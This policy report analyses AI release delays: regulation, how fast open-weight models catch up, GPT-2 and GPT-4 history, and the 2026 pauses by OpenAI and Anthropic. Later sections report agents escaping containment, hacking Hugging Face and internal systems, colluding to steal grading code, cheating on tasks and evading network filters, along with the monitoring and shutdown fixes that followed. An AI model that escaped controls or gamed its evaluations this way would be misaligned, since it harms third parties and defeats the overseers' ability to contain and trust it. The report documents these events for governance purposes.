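The surviving laws provide one indirect way to hold back a model, by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so OpenAI's promise to delay models at its "High" threshold will become enforceable there in January. But a company can rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could drop such a promise, release the model and justify the change afterwards. The fine for a first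 violation is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

Of the four laws, only the EU's gives a regulator a clear way to act against a model after a bad test result. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They don't have to wait for an answer, but under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act allows fines for ignoring the request.

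### Acting too early and acting too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing rules for a new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but can't tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

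A release delay is meant to avoid the dilemma by letting testers study a model before anyone outside depends on it. This works for dangers that testers can find in a laboratory, such as hacking ability, but not for the effects of mass use, such as lost jobs or a gradual decline in students' writing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities are advancing rapidly while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge" (quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw, 2026). A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for good evidence may leave people unprotected (One Giant Leap, *The AI evidence dilemma*, 2026). Collingridge's problem arises because technology becomes hard to change, but the evidence dilemma would remain even if a government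 could withdraw any model overnight, because it would still have to decide whether to withdraw it.

Some writers worry more that legislators will act too early. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, argues that they are rushing ahead with little evidence. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants legislators to intervene only on proven risks at the frontier and to use sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless it is renewed.

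Waiting for proof is a poor rule when the first proof might be an epidemic. Sunset clauses are a much better idea because they reduce the harm from acting early and being wrong.

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that can miss models the laws are meant to cover. CSIS notes that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above that threshold: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. None is a current flagship, and none comes from Anthropic, whose model prompted the alarm over hacking. The count is probably too low, since outsiders have to estimate training compute. Still, a law that covers old models but may not cover newer, more dangerous ones needs quick revision. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and the EU can designate a smaller model directly.

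The European Commission plans to review the EU's Code at least every two years. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of frontier models would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what the serious risks would look like or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had seen this on a small scale in Anthropic's own safety policy. He thinks that requirements on a fixed list that matter very little can easily take 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including all three state laws above, to gather evidence for better rules later.

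He thinks the evidence now exists, mainly because of Mythos Preview, and that the government's first steps are at least a year behind the technology. He wants frontier models regulated like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, which the June restrictions lacked.

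A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more detailed and noticeably less strict than the essay. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review the latest one. A regulator must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, but the framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a particular model goes on sale. OpenAI releases about three main models in six months, so the review of a risky model could easily come after its release. The framework would let a government agency stop a company from deploying further models until the company corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

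The framework is stronger on time for testing. It treats it as a violation if an evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do a high-integrity evaluation. An evaluator who got three days with a model could say so publicly, and the agency could act on it. This rule is more flexible than a fixed waiting period, and it would make a company responsible for a rushed test. However, someone has to decide how much time is sufficient, and an evaluator who hopes to work with the company again may hesitate to complain. Anthropic suggests pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators to reduce that pressure.

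Under one of the framework's optional safeguards, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, only on a listed violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but officials who find a danger the evaluator missed might be unable to stop the release.

Congress would have to pass all this, and Amodei himself says it can take several years to act. Trump has urged Congress to override state AI laws. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposes this unless a rigorous federal law replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode them before writing its own rules, even mandatory disclosure could lapse in the meantime.

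### What the public can contribute

The public has had almost no part in decisions about particular models. Accounts of the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 mention company staff, officials and selected partners, but no public consultation. People have had more chance to comment on rules. The European Commission, for instance, held a public consultation in April and May 2025 on its guidelines for general-purpose models. Under the state laws, people can read a developer's transparency report and tell the state about a serious incident, but usually too late to affect a release.

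Some control of AI companies clearly has political support. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Amodei writes of a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI" and rejects the popular industry view that AI just needs better marketing. But a vote for disclosure is weak evidence that people want slower releases, since someone may distrust AI companies and still want a new model as soon as it is ready.

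Thirty days would be long enough for a short public consultation on a particular model, but far too short for a country to decide how much automation it wants. If the state laws required the transparency report 30 days before general release, outside researchers could point out missing tests, and a hospital or school could say how it expected the model to affect its work. The consultation would be of little use unless the company had to answer the comments. The most sensitive results would have to stay confidential, because the report would also give rivals and attackers a month's notice of what the model can do.

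People also arguably judge a technology better once they can use it. The EU, for instance, reworked its law after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Someone who has used a model for a month knows things about its errors and usefulness that they would not have learned from a safety report. A long delay would leave the public debating a product that only the company and its partners had used.

This argument is much stronger for ordinary uses than for rare dangers. A person who asks a model for recipes learns nothing about whether it could help someone make a virus, and Fable 5's filters were meant to keep its users from seeing its hacking ability at all. Mythos Preview is also a counterexample, since it changed policy in Washington although hardly anyone outside Anthropic's chosen partners had used it. Public experience is therefore a reason to release models whose dangers testers understand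 reasonably well. It isn't a reason to skip the tests. (It also has an economic side, since firms learn by using a model.)

### Deciding before the delay begins

A delay of a few weeks is too short to pass new legislation. Even SB 315, which had templates to copy, took 56 days from its first AI text to the governor's signature, two weeks longer than Anthropic's planned six-week pause. A company that says it is pausing so that society can decide should be able to name a decision that someone could make in that time.

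Others would say that a short delay is enough if the rules already specify what happens after a bad test result. The events of 2026 mostly support this. Officials could act quickly against Fable 5 because export controls already existed. The 30-day federal review has no procedure for a bad result, and doubling its length would not fix that. Even two weeks would be useful if a rule kept models above some risk level off the market until their developers fixed the problem.

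A rule that requires testing before release also has to cover what happens if testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The quality of the test would depend on CAISI's staffing, and companies would benefit from slow testing. If an unfinished test blocked the release instead, companies would have a reason to give testers early access and good tools, but an underfunded agency could delay a safe model for months. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with published reasons.

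Rules made in advance can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw, so officials need a temporary power to stop a release while legislators or judges decide what to do. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency impose a restriction immediately in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A court can rule in weeks if the law requires a quick decision, but few legislatures can act that fast.

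## How long others take to match a model that is held back

To give legislators as long as they usually take, a company would have to hold a model back for a year or more. By then, other developers would probably offer an equally capable one. The time they take to match the held-back model is the follower lag, L in the first section's notation.

### Why a hold expires

The companies that can match a held-back model fastest are those with similar money and skill that are already building a similar one. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the announcement. GPT-5.5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview scores 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.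 OpenAI can hardly have copied much in 16 days, so it must have been far closer than outsiders believed. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so anyone planning a delay faces the same uncertainty about how close rivals are.

Developers with less money follow later, as training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute this to better chips, which provide more computing power per dollar, and better training methods, which produce a better model with the same computing power. Together these raise what they call compute investment efficiency. As it rises, more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model (the performance effect).

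If training efficiency doubles every h months, matching a model that cost C to train will cost C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. A developer with a smaller budget B can afford it after h × log₂(C/B) months. Suppose a model costs $400 million and the cost halves every six months. A developer with $100 million can match it after 12 months, and one with $12.5 million can match it after 30 months.

The performance effect usually keeps the richest developers ahead, because each dollar they spend also buys more capability. The biggest investors will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, which puts them in the best position to warn everyone else. Defenders with access to the newest model may also stay ahead of attackers using an older one. However, a capability that has already spread doesn't become safer when a better model exists. A model that can write working exploits, for example,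 remains just as useful to a criminal.

A weaker developer can take a shortcut called distillation, in which it sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation requires access to the strong model, so delaying the release prevents it, except through partners who already have access.

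Weights can also leak. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not retrieve the ones people had already saved. Within days, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. On March 13, Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

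Meta's restriction on the weights therefore lasted one week. The leak did limited damage because LLaMA was less capable than OpenAI's best models, but a restriction fails easily when it depends on every approved researcher keeping a file private. A preview in which partners send questions to a model on the developer's own computers is much safer because the partners never receive the weights, though thieves could still break in and take them. Pilz, Heim and Brown include industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread, and a government that stole a model might keep quiet about it, leaving the developer to believe the weights were secure.

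### How researchers measure the lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. It is sensible to stop counting when an equal open-weight model is released, because no company can police its use. A closed rival only partly undoes the effect of holding a model back. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, customers could buy hacking ability close to that of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could still monitor how they used it.

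*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on November 4, 2026, after 64 days. It was still the leading open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears and then drops, so figures taken on release days are lower than an average over time.

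Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the benchmark scores, which is a lenient test. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

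The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, finds a much longer lag on the private ones. It records when open and closed models first passed given scores, and choosing those scores takes judgement. In the comments, a reader works out that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, would be five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others, and the author agrees.

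Hacking is the most important ability to measure when studying release delays. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the long attack it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but that its overall ability matched that of a model six months older.

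Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates the lag, by fitting it to METR's time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, which gives another estimate.

| Measured by | Subject | Models or period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 64 days |
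| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, on release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 2026 | 4.4 months |
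| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for how long others take to match a held-back model's hacking ability. There is no clear trend. AISI's figure has fallen since it measured six to ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. Dborin showed in *Prediction* that trend lines can mislead. Extending the line on one popular index put the gap at zero on December 3, 2026, although the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

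These lags are measured from when a closed model goes on sale, but L is measured from when the developer first has the capability. Both Raschka and Epoch AI warn that companies may have had better models in private. If a developer used a model internally for two months before selling it, and an open model matched it four months after it went on sale, L was six months. The true lags are therefore probably longer than those in the table by the length of time each company kept its model private.

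The same lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, with the length of tasks closed models can complete doubling every 5.5 months. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

### When open models caught up with Mythos Preview

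The lag for Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a match. In late September, 175 days after announcing the model, Anthropic said that similarly capable models had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. But on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, five points below Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the safeguarded alternative, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But Anthropic's test measures whether the model can build complete exploits, which matters more to a defender than its exact ranking.

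According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also delayed its release. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Even a short delay like this by a follower adds to L, so L depends partly on what followers choose to do.

Open models make it riskier to install security fixes late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working one-click exploits. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Running costs are also falling. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with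 Opus.

### A worked example

The protected time is the shorter of the hold, D, and the lag, L. Suppose L is eight months, near the top of the measured range. A three-month hold gives three months of protection. A twelve-month hold gives eight, because an equal model is available elsewhere after the eighth month. For the last four months, the developer is mostly keeping a useful product from its customers.

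| Hold (D) | Protected time if L = 4 | Protected time if L = 8 | Waiting with little protection if L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | None |
| 8 months | 4 months | 8 months | None |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |

The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 and the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were both shorter than every lag in the table of measurements, the second by only one day. The companies or the government therefore ended these delays before open-weight competition could. Several of the lags measured in 2026 are shorter than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, so the organisers' assurance that other countries could not catch up in that time would be much riskier today.

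The formula is a simplification, because protection rarely disappears in one day. The first rival model to catch up may be expensive, closed to some customers or hard to run, and it may match the held model at hacking but not at biology. A developer that knows L only roughly has to decide without knowing which row of the table applies, and it should probably review the decision each time a rival releases a model with similar abilities.

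### Giving rivals less to copy

So far the example treats L as fixed, but a release delay can lengthen it by denying rivals a model to distil. Suppose followers would take eight months to catch up if they could query the model from the first day, and each month without access slows them by a quarter of a month. If the model is still held back when they catch up, they do so at month t, where t = 8 + t/4, which gives t = 10⅔. A twelve-month hold would then protect for 10⅔ months instead of eight, and its last 1⅓ months would add no protection.

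With a three-month hold, the protected time is still three months, but L becomes 8¾ months. Followers release their version about three weeks later than they otherwise would. This delay is useful if the original developer sells its model with good filters, because a version without them then reaches the public later. The formula for protected time does not include this benefit.

Nobody knows whether the real figure is a quarter of a month, and it could be close to zero. Followers could not buy access to Mythos Preview, but from April 23 they could buy access to GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking. Holding back a model denies rivals very little when another company sells a similar one. Epoch AI measured a lag of six or seven months for GLM-5.3, only slightly longer than the 5.7 months Lyptus Research found earlier in the year, but the two used different tests, so the comparison can't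 settle the matter. Developers can also make copying harder after release by hiding a model's detailed reasoning and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI made the first staged release of a language model in 2019, and enough is known about it to put actual dates into the formula. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version could continue a sentence or two into a page of plausible news or fiction. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It released the smallest version and a paper on the model, co-written by Amodei. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

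| Date in 2019 | Version released | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | None |
| May | 355 million | Nearly 3 months |
| August 20 | 774 million | 187 days |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 264 days |

Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed the output. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. In a later comparison on a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase, found during the staged release, as a reason to release the largest version, since it would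 add little to what people could already do.

OpenAI built a classifier that detected text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but warned that this was too low to rely on alone. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were machine-written, only about 16% of the articles it flagged would be machine-written.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it had seen people discuss misusing it. Researchers at Middlebury showed that misuse was feasible by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because it is equally consistent with GPT-2 never having been very useful to criminals. Someone who posted a few hundred machine-written comments could also easily have escaped notice.

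By August, before the last stage of the release, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, and the AI company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases of their own. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica, which turned out to be weaker than the original, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed similarly to OpenAI's on many tests.

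Counting from the announcement, D was 264 days and L was 189, so the protected time was 189 days, a little over six months. The last 75 days of the hold protected almost nobody. OpenAI had made its followers' work easier by publishing a description of its method, so Gokaslan and Cohen needed neither the model's outputs nor its weights. But the lag would have been even shorter if the other groups hadn't waited voluntarily, and it is harder to get companies that could lose customers to wait than academics.

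Researchers argued over whether OpenAI was being careful or seeking attention. The company had briefed journalists before the announcement, and headlines described a text generator too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, hyping its work and preventing others from reproducing it. OpenAI's defenders answered that the field needed to practise withholding models before it built a truly dangerous one. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

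The critics were largely right about GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards and caused no known disaster. Publicity and caution can also go together, and the attention did not hurt OpenAI. Still, the staged release was a rehearsal with little immediate downside. Few people lost anything important by waiting nine months for the largest version, and researchers got early data on how credible the model's text seemed and how well it could be detected. The greater harm may have been to the credibility of later warnings, since people who remember the alarm over GPT-2 have a reason to discount the next one.

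### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months, from the end of training in August 2022 until March 14, 2023. Before the release, it asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, then trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. But the public could use an early version five weeks before the release, in a chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine without saying that it ran on GPT-4. The chatbot soon became notorious for threatening users and declaring love to them.

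OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race between companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. This suggests that releasing a model speeds up rivals even if they never copy its outputs. Rivals learn from the release that a capability is possible and that customers will pay for it.

Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, so OpenAI could have waited those six months without losing its lead over them. The lag was already shorter for GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares models on benchmarks from their own period, with the best result set to 100. It finds that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o seven months later, in December, with 94.1 points to 95.5. If a developer held a model back for seven months in 2026, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the hold would last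 as long as most of the measured lags, or longer.

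## Company pauses in 2026 and the use of models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic has postponed a training run by at least six weeks. By the shortest measurement that year, open-weight developers needed 64 days to catch up, so competition didn't force OpenAI to end its pauses. The value of the pauses depends on what the companies did with the time. The incidents behind OpenAI's pauses happened before the models involved had any customers, which raises the question of whether release is the right point to delay.

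| Company and step | Dates | What stopped | What continued | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first pause | Two weeks, announced Aug 18 | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, released Sep 3 | Tighter isolation and permissions, more monitoring |
| OpenAI, second pause | Sep 20 to Oct 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools | Customers' use of released models | Training without internet access, faster shutdown |
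| Anthropic, training | November to January or later | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Sales of current models | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work |
| Anthropic, release | Disclosed Nov 30, no end date | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | Work on better misuse filters |
| Anthropic, internal use | Disclosed Nov 30, no dates | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
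| Anthropic, trial wait | 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model | Use of that model for capabilities research | Other uses of it, and research with older models | Too early to tell |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the danger. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being told to target it, they also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

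METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board. (An agent is a running copy of a model with its own task and tools, so one or two models can produce hundreds of agents.) About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

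This mundane motive isn't reassuring, because if training rewards a model for high scores, the model may look for the scoring rules in any test. Companies should therefore expect more such incidents. OpenAI later disclosed that an internal model had tried to cheat on a theorem-proving task and, in the process, published a researcher's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also got out of internal tests over the summer.

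A release delay is supposed to leave time for dangerous-capability evaluations, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during such an evaluation. More weeks of testing in the same environment would have given the agents more chances to escape. A slower schedule could have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to secure the environment before the test began.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down on August 18: the Hugging Face incident and, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*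 (2026) adds that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and began rewriting its safety rules. The company also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Companies had already committed to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. METR's comparison of safety policies lists such commitments among their common elements. OpenAI's August pause is limited evidence that these commitments affect what companies do, because OpenAI had also just had a very public break-in and might not have paused because of a worrying test result alone.

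The pause did not stop Astra's release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. The public therefore had at least 16 days' warning that Astra might be this dangerous, but learned of OpenAI's conclusion only two days before the release.

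If the two weeks ran from the announcement, they ended the day OpenAI confirmed the designation. During that time, OpenAI held back training that would have made its models stronger while it prepared to sell the model that had helped cause the alarm. These decisions are compatible, because limits on customers can reduce misuse and better isolation reduces the danger from models in training. But the pause gave outsiders no extra time to examine Astra.

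The pause also failed to solve the isolation problem. Another OpenAI model got out of a restricted environment 33 days after the announcement. Either two weeks was too short for the repairs, or OpenAI spent the time on the wrong weaknesses.

### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot, the model found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

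OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It announced the pause about five days later, hours after disclosing several other incidents. Before work could resume, OpenAI required staff to confirm that the fixes worked and to finish more adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the defences. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new run with changes intended to improve the model's alignment.

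OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1. Three weeks later, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is a much stronger measure than repairing one filter, because a filter has to block every route out, including those nobody has thought of.

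OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better to find such gaps through deliberate testing than during a training run. People still need to search for gaps as well, because a model trying to escape could leave a route out of its report.

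Under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide to give the order, and in September a person knew about the alert for two and a half hours before anyone stopped the run. The automatic stop is more important, if it works, because it doesn't depend on anyone making a decision.

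During the pause, OpenAI also published its proposal for safety documentation during training. It wanted this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The company was still working on a framework for the documentation at the time, and it resumed training three days later. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

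The September pause is the best example from 2026 of a short delay that produced something useful. OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and conditions for restarting, and it later described defences that address the fault directly. Some of this work might have happened anyway, but engineers can rebuild a training environment more safely when no powerful model is running in it. The pause seems to have slowed OpenAI only slightly. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier time horizons grow by about 7% in 11 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, two days less than the gap before GPT-5.6 Sol.

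However, the work mostly concerned containment. A model without internet access can't contact an outside chatbot, but it may still try. Finding out why models try to get around restrictions, and training them not to, will take far longer than 11 days.

### Anthropic's separate delays

News organisations disagree about what Anthropic delayed for six weeks. Johnson reports that it was the public release of the company's latest model. Rojas, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) report that it was training. Amodei confirms in his essay that it was training.

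The confusion is understandable, because Amodei also described a pause in releases. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Eadicicco's report of a release pause is correct about this measure, which is separate from the six-week delay. Amodei gave no length for this pause. In the same passage, he described a third delay, in which Anthropic limited staff use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

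Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the training delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work that includes alignment. If they all stay for six weeks, they will do the equivalent of more than eleven years of work by one person. Anthropic could have moved them without delaying training, but the delay makes it easier to spare people who would otherwise be running it.

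Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of Anthropic's commercial risk, but we can't infer from it how much safer the next model will be. The delay was still under way in early December, so nobody could yet judge its results.

**The release pause.** Misuse classifiers, such as those Anthropic put on Fable 5, are filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Amodei wrote that the existing ones were not good enough for more capable models. Release is the right point to delay in this case, because the danger comes from customers and the filters are needed only for customer use. The pause can sensibly end when the filters are good enough, but Anthropic decides what counts as good enough and has an interest in reaching that point soon.

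Amodei describes the 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. Staff could use the time to check whether the model deceives them or sabotages its work before it starts helping to build its successor.

The wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because staff can continue with older models. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, the setback is 14 × (1 − 1/r) days of progress. That is a little over one day for a model that makes research 10% faster, and seven days for a model that doubles its speed. This is a reasonable design for an experiment, since the setback is small when a new model barely speeds up research and larger when it speeds it up a lot. But even the largest possible setback is small. Häggström supposes that it takes six more generations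 of Claude to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to the levels of capability he fears. Six waits would add at most 84 days to that process.

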